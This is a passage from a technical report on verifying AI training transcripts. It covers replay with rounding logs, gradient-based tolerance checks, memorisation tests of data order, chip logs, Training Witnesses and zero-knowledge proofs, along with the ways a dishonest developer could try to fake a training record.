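Srivastava and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and on GPT-2 (117 million), which they fine-tuned on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They calculated in 64 bits and rounded to 32. For every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, the repeated run ended with exactly the same weights as the original. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

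Exact matches also make it easy to settle a dispute. Each side hashes all its checkpoints, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. If the two final hashes match, all the checkpoints match. If not, the two sides compare the hashes for each half of the run, pick the earliest half that differs, and divide that half the same way. With 1,024 checkpoints, they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree in ten rounds. A judge can then tell which side is wrong by repeating only the segment that ends at that checkpoint.

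This protects an honest Prover from a careless or dishonest Verifier much better than a distance and a tolerance can. However, one side has to repeat the whole run before the search can begin. A regulator that couldn't repeat the whole run could presumably use the same rounding logs to repeat a random sample of segments exactly. The odds of picking a false segment would be the same as before, but a false segment could no longer pass by falling within the tolerance.

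The logs are large, at about 20 megabytes per GPT-2 step after compression, for a batch of only 512 tokens. If the log grew in proportion to the number of tokens, the 8.8-billion-token GPT-2 run described earlier would need about 340 terabytes, though the model takes up half a gigabyte. Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, because the second party had to correct only about 21 roundings per step out of roughly 92 million entries. But nobody can yet predict which entries it will need.

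A dishonest Prover might also tamper with the log, since the Verifier follows it. If n numbers in a run are near a rounding boundary, there are up to 2^n combinations of rounding choices, and the Prover could look for one that gives a model it prefers. But every resulting model would come from the declared data and settings, and these models differ from one another less than models trained on the same data in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues think this leaves little room for abuse, though they would like to see more research.

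They leave training across many chips to future work, although developers train large models this way. *OVIG* also describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in optimised training, where software merges operations, changes the schedule and mixes number formats. The exact repeats on a single GPU type suggest that a Verifier may be able to avoid some of these problems by using the same type of chip as the Prover.

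### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* assumes that runs will differ and tries to measure the difference more precisely. The verifier repeats a segment as usual, then calculates the gradient on the same batch of data at both its own end point and the reported checkpoint. If the two sets of weights are nearly the same, the two gradients should be too.

A single distance can hide a large error in a few places. If honest noise changes each of a million numbers by 0.001, the Euclidean distance is 1. A false record that changes only one number, by 0.9, has a smaller distance of 0.9. *OVIG* therefore sorts the differences by size and checks them at many points, from the smallest 1% up to the largest. The limit at each point comes from repeating honest training on different GPUs, multiplied by three as a safety margin. The experiments used ten GPU types, nine from NVIDIA and one from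 AMD.

To save time, the Verifier can compare a random sample of the numbers. Using 200,000 out of 24.9 million made this part of the check 207 times faster and hardly changed the limits. But the sample would miss an error in a single number more than 99% of the time, so sampling loses some of the advantage that comparing individual numbers has over measuring a single distance.

Su and colleagues, who developed the system, tested it on a language model with 4 billion weights (Qwen3-4B), the text classifier BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each test, they faked 200 of 1,000 segments by leaving out a tenth of the data in each batch, reusing old gradients, calculating with fewer digits than declared or slightly changing the input data. *OVIG* caught all the fakes, usually by a factor of at least 1,000.

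In a harder test, a dishonest trainer who knew the limits tried to change particular predictions without exceeding them. The trainer targeted predictions that were easy to change because the model only just preferred the right answer. The table shows how often the trainer succeeded when the verifier checked the distance between weights and set the tolerance at the largest error found in honest training.

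| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

With *OVIG*'s limits, the success rate was zero in every case. The results for weight distance cast serious doubt on the original method, and they get worse as segments get longer, because a dishonest trainer can use the extra room that the Verifier allows for noise. A regulator that relied on a simple distance between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart could miss deliberate changes to a model's behaviour.

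False alarms were uncommon. Without the safety margin of three, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the margin, limits from one dataset rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments from another, though the average across all such changes of setting was 0.055%. If the Verifier checked 25 segments, about 1% of honest trainers would fail at the average rate and about 24% at the 1.1% rate.

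*OVIG* uses optimistic verification, which means the customer accepts the result unless a check finds something wrong. The trainer pays a deposit and loses it if a check fails. A committee repeats a random sample of segments, chosen after the trainer has committed to all of them. Most of the committee must be honest for the system to work. For a run of a million steps, with 2,000 steps per segment and five members checking 5% of the segments, the system adds an estimated 14.3% to the computing needed for training. That estimate leaves out the computing needed to set the limits.

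The committee would check 25 of the 500 segments in such a run. It would catch the trainer about 93% of the time if a tenth of the segments were false, but only 5% of the time if just one were. The zero success rate applies to the segments that the committee opens. For the rest, *OVIG* relies on the deposit to make cheating unprofitable, which would work better against a company than against a state.

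*OVIG* estimates that Srivastava and colleagues' method of exact repetition would need 4.75 times as much extra computing as its own method and about 1,149 times as much storage. These figures are for a job that trains only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion weights. *OVIG* has to save only the weights that change, while the rounding log has to cover the calculations in the whole model, so *OVIG*'s storage advantage would be much smaller if the job trained every weight.

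The main reason for caution about using *OVIG* for regulation is that its experiments did not cover training a large language model from scratch. Most of them adjusted a small part of an existing model, and even the largest adjusted about 1 billion weights and tested only whether honest training would pass. Training from scratch changes all of a model's weights, often over trillions of tokens. The verifier would need new limits for this, based on honest runs on comparable hardware. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the running memory of past gradients, which many training methods use at every step.

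## Do the checkpoints show which data they were trained on?

A Verifier has enough compute to repeat the training for only a few segments, so it also needs a check that takes less compute. It can run the saved checkpoints, without further training, on the data they were supposedly trained on. Models tend to predict their training data better than new data. Choi and colleagues found that this advantage is largest for the most recent training data and shrinks as training continues. Each checkpoint therefore contains a temporary trace of the segment before it, and a Verifier can look for that trace in every checkpoint in a transcript.

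### Measuring memorisation

A low loss on a document doesn't show that the model trained on it, because some documents are simply easy to predict. Choi and colleagues therefore compare each document with the validation data, which the Prover must leave out of training. For a data point d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = (mean loss on the validation data at W) − (loss on d at W)

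A positive score means that the model predicts d better than it predicts typical unseen data. But an easy document can have a positive score before the model ever trains on it, so they also measure how much the score changes over a segment:

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_(i−1))

Suppose a document belongs to segment 7. At checkpoint 6, the model's loss on it is 3.20 and the mean validation loss is 3.12, so its memorisation is −0.08. At checkpoint 7, the two losses are 3.05 and 3.10, so its memorisation is +0.05, a rise of 0.13. The loss on the document fell by 0.15, but 0.02 of that was general improvement, because the mean validation loss also fell by 0.02.

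### The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments

The main experiment used the 124-million-weight GPT-2 run described earlier, which had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The run used web pages from a public collection called OpenWebText and ended just before the model had trained on all of them once. Choi and colleagues also tested three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, published both the checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, so these models come with most of a genuine transcript.

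If the transcript is true, the model's average memorisation of a segment's data should peak at the checkpoint that ends the segment. It did for all 18 GPT-2 segments. Before that checkpoint, the model predicted the segment's data about as well as the validation data. Afterwards, its advantage on the segment's data gradually declined.

The same pattern appeared around the middle of the Pythia runs and was clearer in the model with 1 billion weights than in the one with 70 million. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through the same data twice in different orders. A further run with another data order confirmed that the effect depends on when the model sees the data.

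In a typical segment, most of the data points had a larger change in memorisation than the median for the whole dataset, so the effect isn't caused by a few unusual documents. Choi and colleagues could therefore still see the pattern in a random sample of 1% of the data, and sometimes 0.1%.

### Testing the order of the data

The seed rule fixes the order in which the Prover must train on the data, and memorisation can show whether the Prover followed that order.

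1. For a given checkpoint, the Verifier takes a random sample from the whole training dataset and finds the median change in memorisation.
2. It then samples data points from the segment that supposedly led to the checkpoint, and counts how many have a change above that median.
3. If the checkpoint has no special connection with the segment, each point has a 50% chance of being above the median, like a coin toss.

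Suppose that 65 of 100 sampled points are above the median. The probability of getting at least 65 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is

(1 ÷ 2^100) × [ C(100, 65) + C(100, 66) + … + C(100, 100) ] ≈ 0.0018

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 100. Chance alone would produce such a result only about 0.2% of the time, so the Verifier can be fairly confident that the model had recently trained on data from that segment.

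A weaker effect is harder to see in one segment. Chance would produce 55 or more out of 100 about 18% of the time. But if all 18 segments of the GPT-2 run gave 55, the total would be 990 out of 1,800, and chance would produce a total at least that high about once in 80,000 times. Combining segments makes the test much more sensitive, but a false segment could then go unnoticed among 17 genuine ones, so Choi and colleagues also test each segment separately. If one fails, the Verifier repeats the test with a larger sample, and if it fails again, the Verifier investigates further or rejects the transcript.

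When the Prover has to use the seed rule, any change to the dataset changes the training order. So if the checkpoints match the order derived from the reported dataset much better than they match a random one, the Prover can't have written that dataset after training. But a checkpoint would also pass this test if the model had trained on only half of the segment's data, or on all of it plus something else.

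### How much of the declared data could be missing?

A Prover may also claim to have trained on more data than it did. Declared data that the model never saw should look like validation data. Choi and colleagues use this to put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the Prover left out of training.

The Verifier first finds the change in memorisation that separates the lowest 10% of the validation data from the rest. It then checks what share of the segment's data falls below the same line. If the model really trained on the data, few points should be that low. Let κ be the fraction of the segment that the Prover left out. Then

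share of the segment below the line = (1 − κ) × (share of the used data below the line) + κ × 0.10

The first term can't be negative, so the total is at least κ × 0.10. Dividing by 0.10 gives

κ ≤ (share of the segment below the line) ÷ 0.10

Suppose that 3% of the segment's data are below the line. The ratio is 0.03 to 0.10, so the Prover left out at most 30% of the segment. The true figure may be much lower, because data that the model did train on can also fall below the line. If 1% of those data do, the Prover left out about 22% of the segment, and if 3% do, it left out nothing. A high ratio is therefore a reason to repeat the segment, but it doesn't prove that data are missing.

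The Verifier also needs a large enough sample. If it tests 100 points and three are below the line, the true share could be as high as 8%, which would raise the upper limit from 30% to 80%. A 1% sample of one GPT-2 segment is about 4,800 passages of 1,024 tokens. With that many passages, a measured share of 3% would be accurate to within about half a percentage point, which puts the limit between 25% and 35%.

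The calculation assumes that omitted data would behave like the validation data. The seed rule supports this assumption because it selects the validation data at random from the Prover's dataset.

### Four simulated spoofs

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of spoof to see which checks would catch them.

| Spoof | Simulation with GPT-2 | Memorisation tests | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
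| Two runs joined together | The transcript switches to a second run after checkpoint 9 | Caught it | The weights jump at the join |
| Interpolated checkpoints | The checkpoints after the fifth are weighted averages of two real ones | Caught it | The validation loss looks normal |
| Undeclared extra data | One segment has 50% more data from the same source, or 5% more from GitHub | Missed it | The weights move unusually far, and repeating the segment gives a different result |
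| Declared data never used | One segment lacks 5%, 50% or 95% of its data | Caught it | Repeating the segment should confirm it |

A Prover can join two runs and claim they were one, which hides everything that happened in the second run before the join. All the segments except one are genuine, so a Verifier who repeated a few random segments would probably notice nothing. But the distance between the checkpoints on either side of the join is abnormally large, as in the earlier tests on image classifiers. Memorisation also changes at the join. A GPT-2 checkpoint normally shows some memorisation of several earlier segments as well as the latest one. After the join, memorisation of the segments before it stops abruptly, because the second run had not recently trained on those data.

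The Prover can hide the jump by interpolating, which means inventing intermediate checkpoints so that no single change is suspiciously large. It then claims that ordinary training produced them. In the simulation, the validation loss curve for the invented checkpoints overlapped that of a normal run. However, the checkpoints had no special connection with the data the Prover assigned to them, and a 1% sample was enough to show this. Choi and colleagues got the same result when they interpolated between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the largest Pythia model. They suggest that if a Prover trained each invented checkpoint a little to try to create the missing traces, the additional movement of the weights might expose it, but they didn't test this.

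The memorisation tests detected none of the undeclared extra data, because the Verifier can only run them on data it has, and the declared data left their normal traces. Liu and Sharma see this weakness in statistical tests of training data.

More training usually moves the weights further, so the segment with extra data stood out when Choi and colleagues plotted the distance between neighbouring checkpoints. When they repeated the segment with only the declared data, the result was further from the reported checkpoint than hardware noise could explain. This worked even for the 5% from GitHub, about 25 million tokens or 0.3% of the whole run. In the smallest Pythia model, they increased the data in one of 143 segments by 1/32. Repeating the segment revealed the addition, but the change in weights looked suspicious only when the segment was in the middle of training. At the start or end, a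 Verifier would have needed another reason to choose that segment to repeat.

Extra data in every segment would raise all the distances, so no segment would stand out. This is one reason Choi and colleagues' full protocol also repeats some segments chosen at random. A Prover could also keep the distances normal by replacing some declared data with undeclared data, so that each segment still has the right amount. The limit on missing data is meant to catch this, because the model wouldn't have trained on all the declared data.

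In the tests for missing data, Choi and colleagues used 1% samples and repeated the calculation with 20 random seeds. The limit was low for the honest segment and consistently higher when even 5% of the data were missing. When half were missing, the changes in memorisation formed two separate groups, one for data the model had seen and one for the rest.

The limit was also low for honest segments of the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but it was too loose to be useful for the 70-million-weight model. The limit for the largest model was only about 5% even when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. A developer could therefore save fewer checkpoints, though a Verifier couldn't then rule out that a few percent of the data were missing.

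### What these tests can miss

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could get past all these checks. The declared data look normal, the weights move only slightly further than usual, and random checks will probably miss the affected segments.

Memorisation checks can also miss small direct edits to the weights, which may change what a model does without noticeably affecting how well it predicts its recent data. In the targeted attack described earlier, from the fine-tuning experiments in *OVIG*, the dishonest trainer could alter 86% of the chosen predictions of the 4-billion-weight language model and still pass a memorisation check. The success rate was the same with no check, so a memorisation check is no substitute for a precise comparison with repeated training.

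Choi and colleagues mostly tested each spoof on its own. They warn that a combination of spoofs might pass tests that would catch each one separately, and that a Prover might misreport its settings to make large changes in the weights look normal. They leave open whether this is possible without making the model worse.

All the experiments used language models that saw their data only once or twice. Image models often go through a smaller dataset many times, so the most recent pass may not stand out as clearly, and the tests might need to change.

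The signal can also be weak late in training. In the last 18 checkpoints of the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the changes in memorisation for the latest data overlapped almost completely with those for the validation data. The two were still clearly different in the 1-billion-weight model, so size seems to help. The signal may be weaker in many newer models than in the GPT-2 run, because their learning rate finishes close to zero, while the GPT-2 run's fell only to a tenth of its peak.

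### Do larger models show the same traces?

Later research supports the idea that training order leaves traces in larger models, although most of it tests the final model instead of comparing neighbouring checkpoints. The strongest evidence comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, in which Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether a model gives higher probabilities to passages it saw later in training. They used Pythia and OLMo models, and fine-tuned versions of them, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights.

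The correlations were tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million passages of 64 tokens each. A correlation's size relative to random variation is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 therefore gives 0.3 with 1,000 passages, which is indistinguishable from noise, but 10 with a million, which chance would almost never produce.

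The order of the first pass through the data also remained detectable after much more training. The p-value was below 10^−10 for an OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after that pass, and below 10^−4 for one trained on another 2.3 trillion.

The same test seems to have found an error in a published training record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The model's probabilities instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10^−60. The error appears to have been unintentional, but the result shows that a test of data order can expose a false claim about which dataset produced a model, even without intermediate checkpoints.

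### Learning rate and the amount of data

The last data a model trains on don't always leave the clearest trace. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well finished models predicted each batch of their own training data. They used 600 training runs and models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. The models predicted some parts of the training sequence better than others, which again supports the idea that the order leaves a trace, but the best-predicted part often came well before the end.

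Most developers train language models with a method called AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The final weights are therefore a weighted average of all the updates made during training. The share of update i is

c_i = η_i λ × (1 − η_(i+1) λ) × (1 − η_(i+2) λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

Here η_i is the learning rate at step i, λ is a setting called weight decay, and T is the last step. If ηλ stays at 0.001, the last update has a share of 0.1%, and an update 1,000 steps earlier about 0.037%. So later data normally count for more. But if the learning rate falls to zero, so does the share of the last updates. Bergsma and colleagues add a correction for early updates, which lose more influence than this formula implies because the rest of the model keeps changing.

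In one of their experiments, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. The finished model was best at predicting the data from just before the drop, and worse at predicting the data that came after it. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning. The latest data were the easiest to detect when the learning rate was constant, but data from towards the end of training became much harder to detect when the rate fell.

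A Verifier should therefore expect the memorisation tests to be less reliable in the final segments, and should repeat more of those segments to compensate. False claims about data matter less when the learning rate is almost zero, because such data can hardly have changed the model. The difficult period is slightly earlier, when the learning rate is falling but still high enough for data to have an effect, because developers often save their best or most specialised data for this part of training.

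Bergsma and colleagues also found that the differences between early and late data shrank as the amount of data per weight increased. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 model was trained on about 71 tokens per weight. Current models are often trained on far more, so a Verifier may need larger samples to see the same effect.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted known texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions, but both sizes memorised less when the dataset was 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. The largest models also have the largest datasets, so their traces could be stronger or weaker than those in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

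When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-weight model showed no memorisation of them in their tests, while texts inserted in the last quarter had the strongest effect. A Verifier looking for a join between two runs should therefore compare each checkpoint with the segments just before it. It may be normal for traces of much older data to be missing.

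### Single documents and large collections

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how training on a document once affects a model whose full training history is public. They repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. This stage covers 50 billion tokens, and the learning rate falls steadily to zero. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The control was the official model, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order.

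Among 4,832 pairs whose documents the model had never seen before, one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average by the end of training. This is good evidence that recent data leaves a trace even in a small model trained on a very large amount of text with a learning rate that ends at zero.

The trace was too faint to identify individual documents reliably. With false alarms limited to 1%, the basic test identified only 3.8% of the documents the model was trained on, even with the control model for comparison, and an improved version identified 8.8%. But 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection of documents 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

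A Verifier wouldn't normally have such a perfect control model, but it would have the checkpoint from just before each segment. The nearest equivalent in the study was the checkpoint from before the whole stage. With that as the control, the test needed 87 pairs, still far fewer than the thousands of data points a Verifier could sample from one segment. The result supports Choi and colleagues' decision to focus on large false claims. Single documents become easier to identify if the model sees them repeatedly. The test caught most of the inserted scientific papers somewhere between four and eight exposures.

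Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about individual documents. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to 1 billion weights for comparison. Under typical training conditions, their test ranked a document from the training data above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a 140-million-weight model they examined more closely, examples seen late in training were easier to identify than those seen early.

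Banaei and colleagues also found that training on scientific papers made it easier for the model to predict other scientific papers that it hadn't trained on. This general improvement was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of training on a particular paper. If a Prover skipped some of its declared papers but trained on similar ones, the model might appear to have trained on the skipped papers too, which could affect the limit on missing data. A Verifier can reduce this risk by comparing each kind of document with validation data of the same kind.

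The traces faded quickly at first. Documents from the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. A Verifier with a transcript can measure the effect of each segment's data near its peak, but one with only the final model can measure only what remains. Banaei and colleagues' checkpoints came, on average, 495 updates after the documents they inserted, so they probably underestimated the peak.

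### Traces in a model's internal calculations

Memorisation tests use only the model's loss. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked instead at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. Each set was about different people, whose names they replaced with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. When they averaged the activations for each set, the six averages lay along a line in the order of training.

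A simple classifier could tell people in the first set from people in the last about 90% of the time, including people it had not been trained on. After the model had made 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern also appeared in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and in three Qwen models. Differences in loss or in the model's confidence didn't fully explain it, so activations might give a Verifier evidence that the memorisation tests don't provide. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning in separate stages, and left open whether the method could recover the order of data in the much longer training that comes before fine-tuning.

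## Do hardware records and cryptographic proofs rule out false transcripts?

Memorisation tests and repeated segments both check a transcript after the Prover has written it. A record made during training would give a Verifier stronger evidence. Researchers have proposed logs kept by the chips, software that records every training step, and cryptographic proofs that the Prover did the arithmetic correctly.

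### What a chip's log shows about timing

In Shavit's monitoring scheme, firmware hashes the weights in a chip's memory at random moments. Shavit suggests that the firmware could also log a hash of the Prover's data and settings before training starts. An inspector who later reads the log can see that the Prover chose its data before the firmware hashed the weights.

Suppose the chip logs the commitment on 1 March and takes a snapshot on 20 March. To explain the snapshot with a false history, the Prover must have committed to innocent data that lead to the weights in it. On 1 March the Prover didn't know what those weights would be, because the training hadn't happened yet and nobody could predict when the firmware would take the snapshot. Once it has the weights on 20 March, it could look for such data, but it can no longer change the commitment.

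The argument fails if the Prover had already trained the model in secret, on chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. If it could find innocent data that lead to the same weights, it could commit to that data on 1 March and then load the finished model onto the monitored chip. The log's reliability therefore depends on how complete the directory of chips is.

The Verifier also has to trust the firmware. The chip must reject any version that the chipmaker hasn't signed, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that keep the log. NVIDIA used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. The chip must also block downgrades to older signed versions that lack the log. A Prover might run old firmware all year and update it just before an inspection, so the chip may need to report the date of its update. These measures fail if the chipmaker and the Prover agree to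 build in a back door, which is a real possibility when both are in the same country.

A thief who extracts a chip's private key can sign false log entries, and someone could tamper with the chips before delivery. Shavit doesn't claim to solve supply-chain attacks, but recommends open-source designs for the component that protects the keys, so that outsiders can look for back doors. The Prover also keeps the chips in its own building, and hardware security experts generally accept that unlimited physical access can defeat these protections. Shavit therefore relies on inspectors to look for physical damage afterwards.

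### Attested hardware

Some processors already have a trusted execution environment, an isolated mode in which the chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code it is running. For a transcript, the attestation could record that a genuine chip ran a program with a certain hash on data with a certain hash. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the chip does the ordinary calculation and only adds protection and a signature.

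However, the signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's keys and design. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang object that only a handful of firms make such hardware, which is a problem for a treaty whose parties can't all trust the same firm. They estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install. NVIDIA's current version also lacks the speed and the interface to hash all the traffic between the chips in a server.

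### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma built a system that records every training step without special chips. One program, the trainer, trains the model, while another, the recorder, runs on the same machine and writes a signed log called a witness. The verifier checks the log later and doesn't trust the trainer. Liu and Sharma call the recorder the prover, but in this report the Prover is the developer, who runs both programs.

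The log begins with hashes of the starting weights and the training program, plus a random number that the verifier accepts for only one run. At each step, the system does the following.

1. The recorder hashes the batch of data, and takes fingerprints of the weights and of the running memory of past gradients.
2. The trainer updates the weights, and the recorder takes new fingerprints.
3. The recorder uses everything logged so far to decide at random whether to check the step. In the experiments, the chance was 1%.
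4. If it checks the step, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared program again and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry together with a hash of the previous entry, using a key that it then discards.

The trainer has to finish each step before the recorder decides whether to check it, so the trainer can't cheat only on unchecked steps. It also can't change an old entry without invalidating the hashes that follow.

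Hashing all of a model's billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the recorder stores weighted sums of them instead. Suppose a row of the model has two weights, a and b, and the recorder stores 0.6a + 0.8b. If a cheat raises a by 0.4, the sum goes up by 0.24, and the only way to hide this is to lower b by 0.3. Storing more sums per row forces the cheat to alter more weights at once, so with 100 sums, any hidden change must affect at least 101 weights in that row.

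The verifier checks the signatures and that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended. It also confirms that the final model matches an entry in the log and that the recorder made the random checks correctly. The verifier doesn't repeat any training itself, because the Prover's own machine has already done that.

If the recorder checks 1% of steps, it will catch a single false step 1% of the time, and at least one of 300 false steps about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The verifier counts an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a Prover could keep restarting until no false step came up for checking.

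These odds apply to a trainer that uses undeclared data, because that normally changes the running memory of gradients, which the recorder compares in full. The proven guarantee is much weaker for direct edits to the weights. When the recorder checks a step, it compares the weighted sums and logs one randomly chosen weight. If a hidden edit affects 1,000 weights out of 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of catching it is only 0.01 × 1,000 ÷ 2 billion, or 5 in a billion. In experiments, however, Liu and Sharma tried to design edits to a model with 100 million weights that would leave the sums unchanged, and the sums still exposed every edit they report.

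The log also contains a hash of every short run of tokens in the training data, so a verifier can search it for a particular text. This could help a court determine whether a developer trained on a specific novel, which memorisation tests can't reliably show. But the search only finds exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrase.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the usual memory. They measured this over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a full training run.

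The fast version keeps its keys inside a deliberately scrambled program on the Prover's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the Prover can't copy, alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be good enough for their public leaderboard of research models, but a state could assign its best hackers to breaking the program. They also describe a version that would use cryptographic proofs instead, but they chose the scrambled program because it is faster.

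### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof, like those in *zkUnlearner*, convinces a Verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement could be that the Prover has a dataset with a published hash, and that training on it from specified starting weights with a specified program produces a model with another published hash. The Verifier doesn't have to trust the Prover's hardware or software, because a false statement has almost no chance of passing.

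Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the Prover claims that

A × B = C, where A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8) and C = (19 22 / 43 50)

with a slash between rows. The Verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies both sides by them. B turns (1, 2) into (17, 23), and A turns that into (63, 143). C turns (1, 2) directly into (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the Prover had changed the 50 to 51, C would have given (63, 145). For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the usual way of multiplying them takes a trillion multiplications, but this check takes only 300 million.

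In this example, the Verifier sees the matrices. In a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover first commits to the matrices, then answers random challenges without revealing them. The Prover can use public tables to prove other operations. For example, a function of one 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a table can list every input with its output, and the Prover can show that each pair it used is in the table.

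To prove one training step, the Prover has to prove that the loss, the gradients and the weight update were calculated correctly. It must also show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, which it can do by using the same commitment for both. A run with 18,000 steps would still leave the Verifier with 18,000 proofs to check. To avoid this, each new proof can also show that the previous proof is valid. For example, proof 3 shows that step 3 is correct and that proof 2 is valid, and proof 2 does the same for step 2 and proof 1. The Verifier then needs to check only the last proof.

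Rounding also complicates cryptographic proofs. Most proof systems use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, while GPUs round after each operation. The Prover therefore has to convert the model to whole numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs ran. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for proving a model's output but not for proving its training, where the Verifier wants to know what the GPUs did.

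### The largest proofs so far

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than a model's output, because training takes much longer, keeps changing the model and often involves randomness. Early work in 2023 dealt with logistic regression, a very simple kind of model. The table shows what several later systems achieved. The times for Kaizen and Confidential-DPproof come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the time for zkDL from Liu and Sharma, and the time for VeriLoRA from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

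| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Full training steps | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | A training run that protects the privacy of people in the data | A classifier for small images (CIFAR-10) | Up to about 100 hours |
| zkDL (2025) | Full training steps | 10 million weights | Less than a second per step |
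| VeriLoRA (2026) | A step of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | How well a finished model scores | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Proving the 78,000 steps in Jia and colleagues' image-classifier runs would take more than two years at Kaizen's speed. zkDL is much faster, but its model is less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-2. VeriLoRA works with a much larger model, but nearly all of that model's weights stay fixed.

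In zkLLMPoT, the Prover commits to the weights, the auditor chooses some test texts, and the Prover proves how well the model predicts them. Although PoT stands for "proof of training", the proof doesn't cover the training itself. A model gets the same score whatever history the Prover claims for it, so this test can't expose a false transcript. It could still help enforce a rule about capabilities without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, so 131 seconds isn't the time for a complete proof.

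ZkAudit, another system in the survey, combines both kinds of proof. The Prover commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data or model. For example, a regulator might ask what share of the documents a public filter flags as exploit code.

### A proposal for frontier models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid proving every step. Their plan combines three kinds of record.

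Before training, the Prover publishes a single hash that covers its training specification, dataset and starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a training step, and the Prover can keep it secret.

At every training step, the Prover hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer. It combines each set into one hash with a Merkle tree, the pairwise hashing that Srivastava and colleagues used for checkpoints. The Prover can later show that a particular number was in the tree by revealing one hash per level, or about 30 for a billion numbers.

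A device that the auditor installs on the network hashes the traffic between servers. Without this outside evidence, the Prover could produce a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. The device also counts messages, which would reveal if the Prover trained for more steps than it declared, but it can't monitor traffic inside a server.

Before training, the auditor must commit to which steps it will check, so that it can't change the selection later. It reveals the selection once the Prover can no longer change its hashes. The Prover then repeats a chosen step on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate numbers into a proof program. The program checks these numbers against the earlier hashes and recomputes a random sample of them, using the GPU's own rounding rules. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers is about 10^−20.

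The choice of which steps to check limits the protection much more. If 1% of the steps are false, checking 1,000 random steps would miss every false one about 4 times in 100,000, but if one step in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks would find a false step only about 1% of the time.

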